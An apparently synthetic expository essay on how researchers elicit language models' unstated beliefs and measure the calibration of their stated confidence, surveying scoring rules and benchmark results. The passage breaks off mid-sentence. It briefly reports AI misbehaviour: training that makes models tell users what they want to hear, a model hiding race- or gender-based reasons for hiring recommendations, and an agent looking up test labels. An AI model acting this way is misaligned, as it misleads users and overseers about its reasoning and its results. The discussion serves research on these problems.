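# Eliciting what language models believe and presuppose beyond their stated answers

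## What does it mean for a language model to believe something it does not say?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models and answer questions about medicine, law, history and many other subjects. If a user asks how sure the model is of an answer, it also writes a number. Researchers who want to know what a model takes to be true usually start from its stated answer and stated confidence, but either can depend on something the model does not state.

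Suppose someone asks a model how much of a common painkiller to take for a headache. The model gives the adult dose and puts its confidence at 95%. It never mentions that it assumed an adult, though nothing in the question ruled out a child.

We would naturally say that this model believes the patient is an adult, though it does not say so. Whether that description is right depends on how the model produced its answer and on what "believing" means, which philosophers disagree about.

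### From text to an answer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers and transforms those lists through many layers. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations. At each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" before it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) follows the prompt "New Orleans is in" through this process. The model uses the activations at the last token to compute the token probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

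Software then builds the answer one token at a time. It picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives an example in which the question "Who directed Fight Club?" might yield "David", and the question plus "David" might then yield "Fincher". This random selection is called sampling, and because of it the same question can get different answers.

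How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting, the temperature T. The model gives each token k a raw score x_k, and the software converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2, even though the model is the same. Another common setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, and a strict enough restriction makes almost any model look consistent. So the spread of a model's answers is poor evidence of its uncertainty unless one knows the settings. Keeling and Street think the least arbitrary choice is the temperature that developers used in training, typically 1, with no restriction on which tokens can be sampled.

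The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. They then adjust it further toward answers that human raters prefer, which, as Herrmann and Levinstein remark, also makes it better at telling users what they want to hear. If the model assumes something like "patients are adults unless stated otherwise", it learned this during training, without anyone needing to enter it as a sentence.

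### What a presupposition is

In linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. The standard test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see what it still conveys. "She stopped smoking" conveys that she used to smoke and that she does not smoke now. "She did not stop smoking" and "Did she stop smoking?" still convey that she used to smoke, but not that she has stopped, so her past smoking is the presupposition.

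Some presuppositions come from the user's question. "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" presupposes a third prize, but she won only two. A model that replies with a year treats the presupposition as true, which linguists call accommodation. Such cases are easier to evaluate in one respect, because the false assumption is visible in the question's wording.

The model itself supplied the assumption that the patient was an adult, which the user never mentioned, and no word like "stopped" in the answer reveals it. Something close to the linguist's test still works. If the model had called the same dose too high, or the user had asked whether it was too high, the model might well still have judged it against an adult body. "Presupposition" in this wider sense covers whatever an answer or an action takes for granted, whether or not the wording shows it. The 95% rests on the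 same assumption, so it may be a good figure for adults but gives little information about a six-year-old.

### Five things an unstated belief might be

"The model believes the patient is an adult, but does not say so" can describe at least five situations.

- The model would state the belief if somebody asked. It left the patient's age out because the question did not call for it, and a follow-up question would bring it out. People are like this most of the time. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, separate occurrent beliefs, which are at the front of someone's mind, from standing beliefs, which are not. They also mention tacit beliefs, with the example that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. Presumably few people have ever had the thought, and nearly everybody would agree at once.
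- The model states one thing and acts on another. It writes that the patient could be any age, then doses an adult. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the case of a model that calls an event 60% likely and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. For anyone who simply maximizes expected winnings, that bet is worth taking at any probability above one third.
- The model represents the fact but does not use it. The user mentions a school nurse, say, and the activations carry the information that the patient is probably a child. The dose comes out the same as it would have without that information.
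- The model uses the fact but cannot report it. Its assumption about age drives the dose, yet when the user asks what the dose depended on, the model cites the severity of the headache. Herrmann and Levinstein worry about a graver version, a model that recommends job candidates partly on race or gender and justifies its choices on other grounds. From the outside it is hard to tell a model that cannot report a reason from one that has learned not to.
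- There is only a regularity in behaviour. Most text about painkillers may concern adults, so the adult dose is the likeliest continuation, and nothing inside the model corresponds to the proposition that the patient is an adult. The evaluator who says "it assumed an adult" has supplied that proposition.

A follow-up question is enough to elicit the belief the model would state if asked, but not the one it cannot report. Philosophical accounts differ on whether the bare regularity is a belief at all.

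### What would count as evidence

Interpretationists hold that a system's beliefs are whatever best predicts its actions. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by Goldstein and Lederman on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Attributing a belief therefore takes plenty of behavioural evidence. Suppose the model also suggests tablets over syrup, warns about alcohol and driving, and never asks for the patient's weight. The hypothesis that it takes the patient for an adult explains all of this behaviour. An interpretationist can then credit the model with that belief, whether or not its activations contain anything that looks like it.

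If we attribute beliefs to a model to explain its behaviour, the obvious worry is that we can do so too easily. A model that recommends an adult dose may believe the patient is an adult, but the same dose would fit a model that believes the patient is a child and wants to harm the child. Wilder concedes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that one can rationalize any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. He answers that the interpreter must hold attributions to a normative standard, an account of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. He grants that it is frustrating that people never fully meet such standards either.

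Representationalists want something inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture: to believe a proposition is to have a representation of it that plays the right role, ready for use in inference and in deciding what to do. Herrmann and Levinstein adapt the idea to language models, on practical grounds. To find out which of two events a person thinks likelier, one can offer a dollar on either and see which the person takes. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. (The behavioural side of that comparison has improved since 2024, as Smolin and Wilder's work on decisions shows.)

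They propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the beliefs we decode from a model's activations should mostly be true on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer. This is only a starting point, because a decoder that tracked "true and easy to verify online" would do nearly as well on this test as one that tracked "true".

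Coherence means logical consistency and stability under rephrasing. If a method finds that a model believes "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also find that the model believes the two statements joined by "and". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

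Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is pragmatic. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then a researcher would have little hope of reading its beliefs on a new subject.

Finally, use requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose researchers shift a model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model then advises someone heading out into the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

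By this standard, the adult assumption is a belief only if the model's activations represent it and that representation affects the dose. Information about age that has no effect on the dose fails the use criterion. If the assumption is only a regularity in the model's behavior, there is no representation to assess, so a representationalist would not call it a belief, though an interpretationist may well do so. If no representation in a model met the four criteria, Herrmann and Levinstein would conclude that talking about its beliefs is not very useful.

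The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, much as being an extravert is being disposed to act and react in extraverted ways, whatever one's brain is like. He defended this account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* and extends it in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. The dispositions include conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, and he does not want to assume that language models have any. So he introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked directly and its other output frequently fits that claim where relevant.

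In the painkiller case, those two points can conflict. When someone asks the model directly whether the patient is an adult, it writes that it does not know, yet its advice fits an adult throughout. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely avow the intellectual equality of the races but often act otherwise. He thinks they are in between believing in equality and not believing in it, so neither description is quite right. An evaluation method that must return either "believes" or "does not believe" will therefore sometimes force a verdict when neither is correct.

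A person's behaviour may also fail to reveal a definite belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, which is a standard objection to older dispositional accounts of belief. One reply is that he would speak up if the political climate changed, but then the evidence for his belief is what he would do under conditions that may be impossible to arrange.

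### Doubts about the whole exercise

Some doubt that language models have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. *Talking about Large Language Models* similarly cautions that such systems are "fundamentally not like us". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. The reply seems right, but it only removes a reason for ruling beliefs out and leaves open whether any given model has them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) goes further on the question of representation, arguing that models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of it.

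Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have the right ones. If they are right, the model's "95%" has no literal meaning, so there is a problem with the stated answer even before we consider any unstated belief.

Keeling and Street are more moderate, and their doubts bear more directly on measurement. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they call the evidence inconclusive and argue that the usual measurements might miss this confidence even if it exists. Token probabilities, for example, apply to pieces of text rather than to the propositions a model might be confident in. The simplest rule would equate a model's confidence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability it gives to "Yes"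 when asked. But "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, so the rule has to add their probabilities. Some probability still goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the rule also has to divide by the total for all the yes-words and no-words. That discards "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into one number. Rewording the question can also change all these figures.

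In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leave open whether a model has real beliefs and desires. With these terms, researchers can study whether the dose a model recommends depends on an unstated assumption about age without first settling that question.

### Which thing holds the belief

Even a quasi-belief has to belong to something, and "the model" is ambiguous. It can mean the trained weights, which stay the same across millions of conversations. It can mean the weights together with the text of one conversation so far. Or it can mean a persona that the model keeps up across many conversations, such as a paediatric nurse a hospital has instructed it to play.

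Assumptions about the same patient can differ between the weights, the conversation and the nurse. A habit of assuming adults when nobody mentions age presumably comes from training, and so belongs to the weights. Once a user writes "he is six", the conversation contains a fact about the patient that the weights do not. The nurse may assume a child from the start. Two conversations that begin with identical text can also diverge, because many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and sampling makes that reasoning vary. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities a model states depend partly on which reasoning it sampled. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to virtual entities that belong to conversation threads, not to the abstract model or the hardware.

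The choice of what counts as the believer affects what a test measures. If an evaluator opens a new conversation to ask what the model had assumed about the patient, they are questioning the same weights but, on Chalmers's view, a different believer. To question the same believer, the evaluator has to ask in the original conversation, where the dose is already in the context and may influence the reply.

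## How are calibration tests built from stated answers?

A calibration test checks whether the confidence a model reports matches how often it is right. An evaluator chooses questions with known answers, gets the model's answer and reported confidence for each, grades the answers and computes a score. Each step involves choices that affect the result.

### Choosing the questions

The questions need checkable answers, and the model has to get some of the questions wrong. If it answers every question correctly, the evaluator learns only whether it states confidence close to 100%.

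ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, kept their 200 multiple-choice questions private so that the answers could not end up in training data. A quarter of the questions are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest concern the exact wording of well-known books, or facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. A model with no clue about the kiosk should pick one of the four options and report 25%.

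An ordinary answer key records what happened but not how likely it was. If a company defaults, for example, that does not show that a 12% estimate of its default risk was wrong. Evaluators usually address this by averaging over many questions. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead simulated small worlds in which they could calculate the exact probabilities. One of their memos describes a paper under peer review. Given the information in the memo, the paper has an 86% chance of acceptance, so they can compare a model's estimate directly with that figure.

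LifeEval, a test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), compares a model's stated confidence with real data. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables then give the actual probability that the person dies within that range of the guessed age.

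### Obtaining a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The ConfidenceBench prompt has instructions to give an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, where 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. This takes one call and works with any model that produces text. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also let models choose phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted into probabilities using a survey of 123 people. The drawback is that the reply is more sampled text, and models presumably pick up people's habits in writing it. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5.

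If the options are lettered, an evaluator can instead read the token probability of the chosen letter, as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) does. This requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial providers do not give. It also works best when the answer fits in one token. Free-form answers split the probability between correct wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

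Reading token probabilities causes another problem when models reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning contains a sentence like "so it must be C", the token probability of C is likely to be very high, even if the earlier reasoning was hesitant. Michael and colleagues had planned to score token probabilities against accuracy and ran into this problem.

Kadavath and colleagues got around the one-token limit by letting the model write an answer freely, then showing it that answer and asking whether it was true or false. They used the probability of "True" as the measure and called it P(True). The models tended to give their own answers too high a probability, but did better when the prompt first listed several other answers they had produced to the same question.

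Later researchers used the name P(True) for different measurements. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they asked the model repeatedly and counted how often it replied "True". Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had the model report the probability in a second call, so their P(True) is a stated confidence. A finding about one version of P(True) may not hold for the others.

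An evaluator can also estimate confidence by asking the question several times and taking the share of answers that agree, ignoring what the model reports about itself. If seven of ten samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the confidence in Canberra is 70%. This method needs no access to probabilities, but it multiplies the computation required, its results depend on the sampling temperature, and it needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. It also assigns high confidence to a false answer that the model has learned and repeats. DeepSeek Flash gave nine wrong answers in Meyer and colleagues' test, and for four of them all three extra samples repeated the error.

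Semantic entropy, which Meyer and colleagues credit to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), also starts from repeated samples. The evaluator groups them by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" fall together, and measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form, with $s_c$ as the share of samples in group c, the formula is

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

If seven samples say Canberra and three say Sydney, the entropy is 0.61. It is 0 if all ten say Canberra, but also if all ten say Sydney. Grouping answers by meaning requires another tool, often a second language model. Entropy is also not a probability, so it can rank answers by certainty but cannot measure whether a model is, say, 10 points overconfident.

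### Marking the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but other formats are harder. Meyer and colleagues used 100 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with answer keys, and initially marked answers by matching text. This method rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". It also rejected the correct number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, eight, because the key wrongly listed ten. After the researchers checked every supposed error by hand and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 88% to 91.9%.

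Mistakes in the answer key matter more for calibration than for accuracy alone, because a correct answer given with 95% confidence looks like overconfidence when the key marks it wrong. But checking only the answers marked wrong introduces a bias of its own. It can only raise measured accuracy, because wrong answers that the key accepted go unchecked.

Tian and colleagues used another language model to judge whether two answers were equivalent, and many researchers do the same. That model's judgments need checking too. When Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles, it marked 20 as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts.

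Some replies contain no usable answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a randomly chosen option with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues excluded replies they could not parse, including 54 such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and kept only questions that every model had answered. This cut their set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. It keeps the comparison between models fair but discards some of the replies in which models expressed doubt most openly.

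### Computing a score

Suppose a model gives n answers. Let $p_i$ be its confidence in answer i, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin, $\bar p_b$, with the share of right answers, $\bar y_b$. It weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin, $n_b$:

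$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared error of each answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect on both. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

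$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Confidence that has nothing to do with correctness gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model gives 0.9 confidence for five answers and 0.6 for five others, and three answers in each group are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and matches it in the second, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. In the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while each right answer at 0.6 adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.85, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.285.

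If the model had written 0.6 on all ten answers, ECE would improve to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, but a user could not tell from the confidence which answers to double-check. The user could not tell from the original figures either, since the model was right 60% of the time at both confidence levels. A more informative set of reports might put 0.8 on five answers, four of them right, and 0.4 on the other five, two of them right.

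| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 (three right), five at 0.6 (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All ten at 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Five at 0.8 (four right), five at 0.4 (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The bottom two rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores, because the Brier score also depends on discrimination. ECE also depends on how answers are binned. If a model gets four out of five answers right with a stated confidence of 0.6 and three out of five right with 0.8, separate bins give an ECE of 0.2, but one wide bin gives 0 because the two errors cancel. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers, and Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly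 comparable.

Opinions differ on how much ranking matters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems right for someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer, but someone with fifty answers and time to check ten needs the ranking to choose which ten.

### Why the Brier score rewards truthful reports

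Suppose a model's real degree of belief in an answer is q, and it reports p. On its own estimate, the answer is right with probability q, so the Brier score it should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, against 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1. The squaring is essential because if the score were the plain distance between p and y, the honest report would have an expected score of 0.42 and a report of 1 would have 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the expected score.

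Statisticians call a score strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not, because a model can bring it close to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model that aims at a low score does best by reporting its actual belief. The ConfidenceBench prompt does not mention the Brier score, so the score gives a model no incentive to do this unless its developers trained it on a similar one. A good score also does not show that a report was sincere. If a model believes its answers at 0.7, reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, it scores better than if it had reported 0.7.

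### Findings from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them not trained on human preferences. The largest had well-calibrated token probabilities on lettered multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration noticeably worse. Models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature corrected most of the problem.

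Tian and colleagues then tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained on human feedback, and found that asking for a probability often worked better than estimating it from ten samples. On trivia, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 from samples and 0.068 from written probabilities, while GPT-4's was 0.078 and 0.024. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses, each with a probability, instead of one guess cut its ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. On questions built around common misconceptions, written confidence was still far off, with an ECE of 0.389 for ChatGPT. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary, Xiong and colleagues found around the same time that written confidence was often too high but better in more capable models.

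Written confidence has since become the standard measurement for commercial models, partly because token probabilities are often unavailable, or misleading after written reasoning. Its advantage over token probabilities may have shrunk. Michael and colleagues found that the two methods had similar ECE for GPT-4o and two Llama models, with written confidence often slightly better. Reasoning also seems to help more than it used to. Tian and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step did not improve their written confidence, but models trained to reason did much better than chat models on LifeEval.

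### How overconfident are newer models?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times each on ConfidenceBench. They also gave the questions to one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

| | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
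| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent, came last by a wide margin, with nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

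ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing at 25%, which earns a Brier score of 0.1875. That comparison is harsher than it looks. A guesser who is right a quarter of the time and reports 25% gets 0.1875, while a model that is right 67% of the time and reports 67% throughout gets 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, so its confidence carried some information even though it "lost" to guessing. Flash-Lite has no such excuse, since writing 55% on every answer would have earned it 0.247.

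The best models were, if anything, underconfident on the unknowable questions. They stated 25% confidence but were right far more often. The volunteer answered only 28% of these questions correctly, so the models may have picked up cues in the options that a person would miss.

Michael and colleagues' study is broader, testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The researchers also preregistered it, publishing their planned analysis in advance. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the gap varied widely between question sets. The models were overconfident on law-school logic, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether supplied answers were true. On science questions and school reading tests, all but the smallest Llama model were underconfident.

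LifeEval shows the same pattern within a single task. When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. One statistical explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

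Reasoning models were much less overconfident. On LifeEval, their average confidence was 53.5% and their actual probability of success was 54.2%, while chat models averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. Some of the models may have seen the life tables in training, so calibration could be worse on other tasks.

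Small open models often report confidence that varies too little to be informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57.2% right but reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, so its stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). The spread of its token probabilities at the start of the answer separated them better (AUROC 0.701), so the model computed something about its reliability that its stated confidence did not reflect. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, but that measure counts how many samples were correct rather than how many agreed, so it requires the answer key and would not be available for a new question.

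Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found similar clustering in three small reasoning models. On maths problems, the models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. Developers can try to fix this by training with a reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty, such as $z - (c - z)^2$, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. But Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a given number is proportional to the probability that the model writes it, so a model that hardly ever writes 0.3 learns little about when 0.3 would be right.

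Their remedy is to show the model examples across the whole range before the reward training starts. The target for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's mark, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For a question the model solves 40% of the time, a right answer gets 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, so the targets still average 0.4. Over eight maths benchmarks, ECE for the model Qwen3-8B was 0.344 before training, 0.145 after reward training alone and 0.086 after both steps. On subjects outside maths, the examples alone lowered ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, which made the numbers more accurate on average, but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, which made them less useful for picking out errors.

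Larger models do better on easy material. In Meyer and colleagues' test, confidence written with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5, and an ECE below 0.05 for both. Agreement among repeated samples had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. P(True) made DeepSeek Flash look underconfident, with a mean of 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909, and ranked Sonnet 5's answers slightly better than its written confidence did. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so small differences between methods mean little.

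Calibration can be much worse on problems at the edge of what a model can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After an audit, 87 were usable. The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

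The model's confidence was still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (23.5%), against 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician could use these ratings to choose which problems to work on, but not as probabilities. The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because a list of problems it rates above 50% will include many that it overrates, and nobody knows how it would have done on problems it rated lower. The model also solved only nine problems, and some of the problems had similar solutions, but a 50-point gap between confidence and success rate is too large to be due to chance.

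### What the score compares

All these scores compare a model's reports with an answer key over one set of questions. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can depend on the questions, as it did between law-school logic and school reading tests, so calling a model overconfident means little without naming the test. The best model can also depend on the questions. Of the 16 models that Dai and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest for credit risk and for detecting hidden messages.

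The answer key also records only one of the outcomes that could have happened. Dai and colleagues point out that an AI agent with access to the test labels can look them up and reach perfect accuracy. Measured against the true probabilities, the same answers are worse than the best possible forecast, because some papers with an 86% chance of acceptance are rejected.

The answer key contains no information about what the model believes. A model that has learned to state 90% confidence on trivia questions, and answers 90% of them correctly, has an ECE of zero whether or not it would act on that confidence. In the painkiller example, an answer key that lists only the adult dose relies on the same assumption as the model's answer, so the evaluator would count both the dose and the stated 95% confidence in the model's favour.

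## Does a model report the same belief when asked in different ways?

An evaluator can compare a model's reports with one another even when nobody knows the right answer, such as the exact chance that a particular patient will fall ill. If the model has a single belief about how likely something is, its answers to different questions about that likelihood should agree.

### A die in a question and a die in a story

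Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compared two ways of finding out what probability a model gives an event. They first asked a multiple-choice question about, for example, a fair six-sided die, such as "What is the probability that the die falls on face 2?", with options like 1/4 and 1/6. They call the option the model selects its Stated Answer.

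The second measurement uses an incomplete text instead of a question. The researchers give the model a short text about a die that has six faces and is equally likely to land on any of them. The text ends with "The die lands on face", and the researchers record the token probabilities of the numbers 1 to 6, rescaled to add up to one. They call the result the model's Revealed Belief. If it matched a fair die, each number would have a probability of one sixth.

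To score the completions, they took the largest gap between the model's probability for any outcome, $p_k$, and the true one, $q_k$:

$$d = \max_k \lvert p_k - q_k \rvert$$

If a model puts 27% on face 1 and spreads the rest evenly, the gap is about 0.10.

The tests covered leading open-weight models of May 2024, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, in more than 500 settings with dice, coins and arbitrary choices. For a single fair die, the Stated Answers were almost always right, but the completions favoured the first outcome, especially when the outcomes were lettered options such as A, B, C and D. For single dice with different numbers of faces, the average gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 across models, and training models to follow instructions did not reduce it. Llama-3-70B also strongly favoured "Left" over "Right" in a choice that the text described as even, and word order did not explain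 the preference.

Mentioning an earlier roll also distorted the completions, even when the text made clear that the rolls were independent. Depending on the model, the probabilities moved toward the earlier number or away from it.

In one respect the completions did better. When the text said that the result was even and greater than 2, ten of 11 models chose a wrong multiple-choice answer at least 95% of the time. For eight of the 11, the completions were off by no more than 0.12 on any outcome. (The two scores are on different scales, so this comparison is loose.)

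A token probability measures which text is likely, and people who write about dice do not report a random sample of rolls. A novelist may have a character throw a six whenever the plot needs one and still know that the die is fair. A model that has learned such habits would complete the sentence unevenly for the same reason. So Mondal and colleagues' claim that the token distribution reflects the model's "exact" beliefs seems too strong. Their result still matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate a die or pick at random, because the bias will appear in what the model writes. It also shows that a model can answer a question about a fact correctly without fully using that fact elsewhere.

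### Numbers that have to fit together

Other tests compare probabilities that a model gives to related statements. The probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability.

The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that puts the chance that the evidence supports a claim at 70%, and the chance that it does not at 60%. Suppose the system treats 70 cents and 60 cents as fair prices for two tickets, each of which pays $1 if its statement is true. It would pay $1.30 for both tickets, but exactly one pays out, so it would lose 30 cents either way. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the system would lose money by selling both tickets. This argument is only about the numbers, not about whether a model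 would accept such bets.

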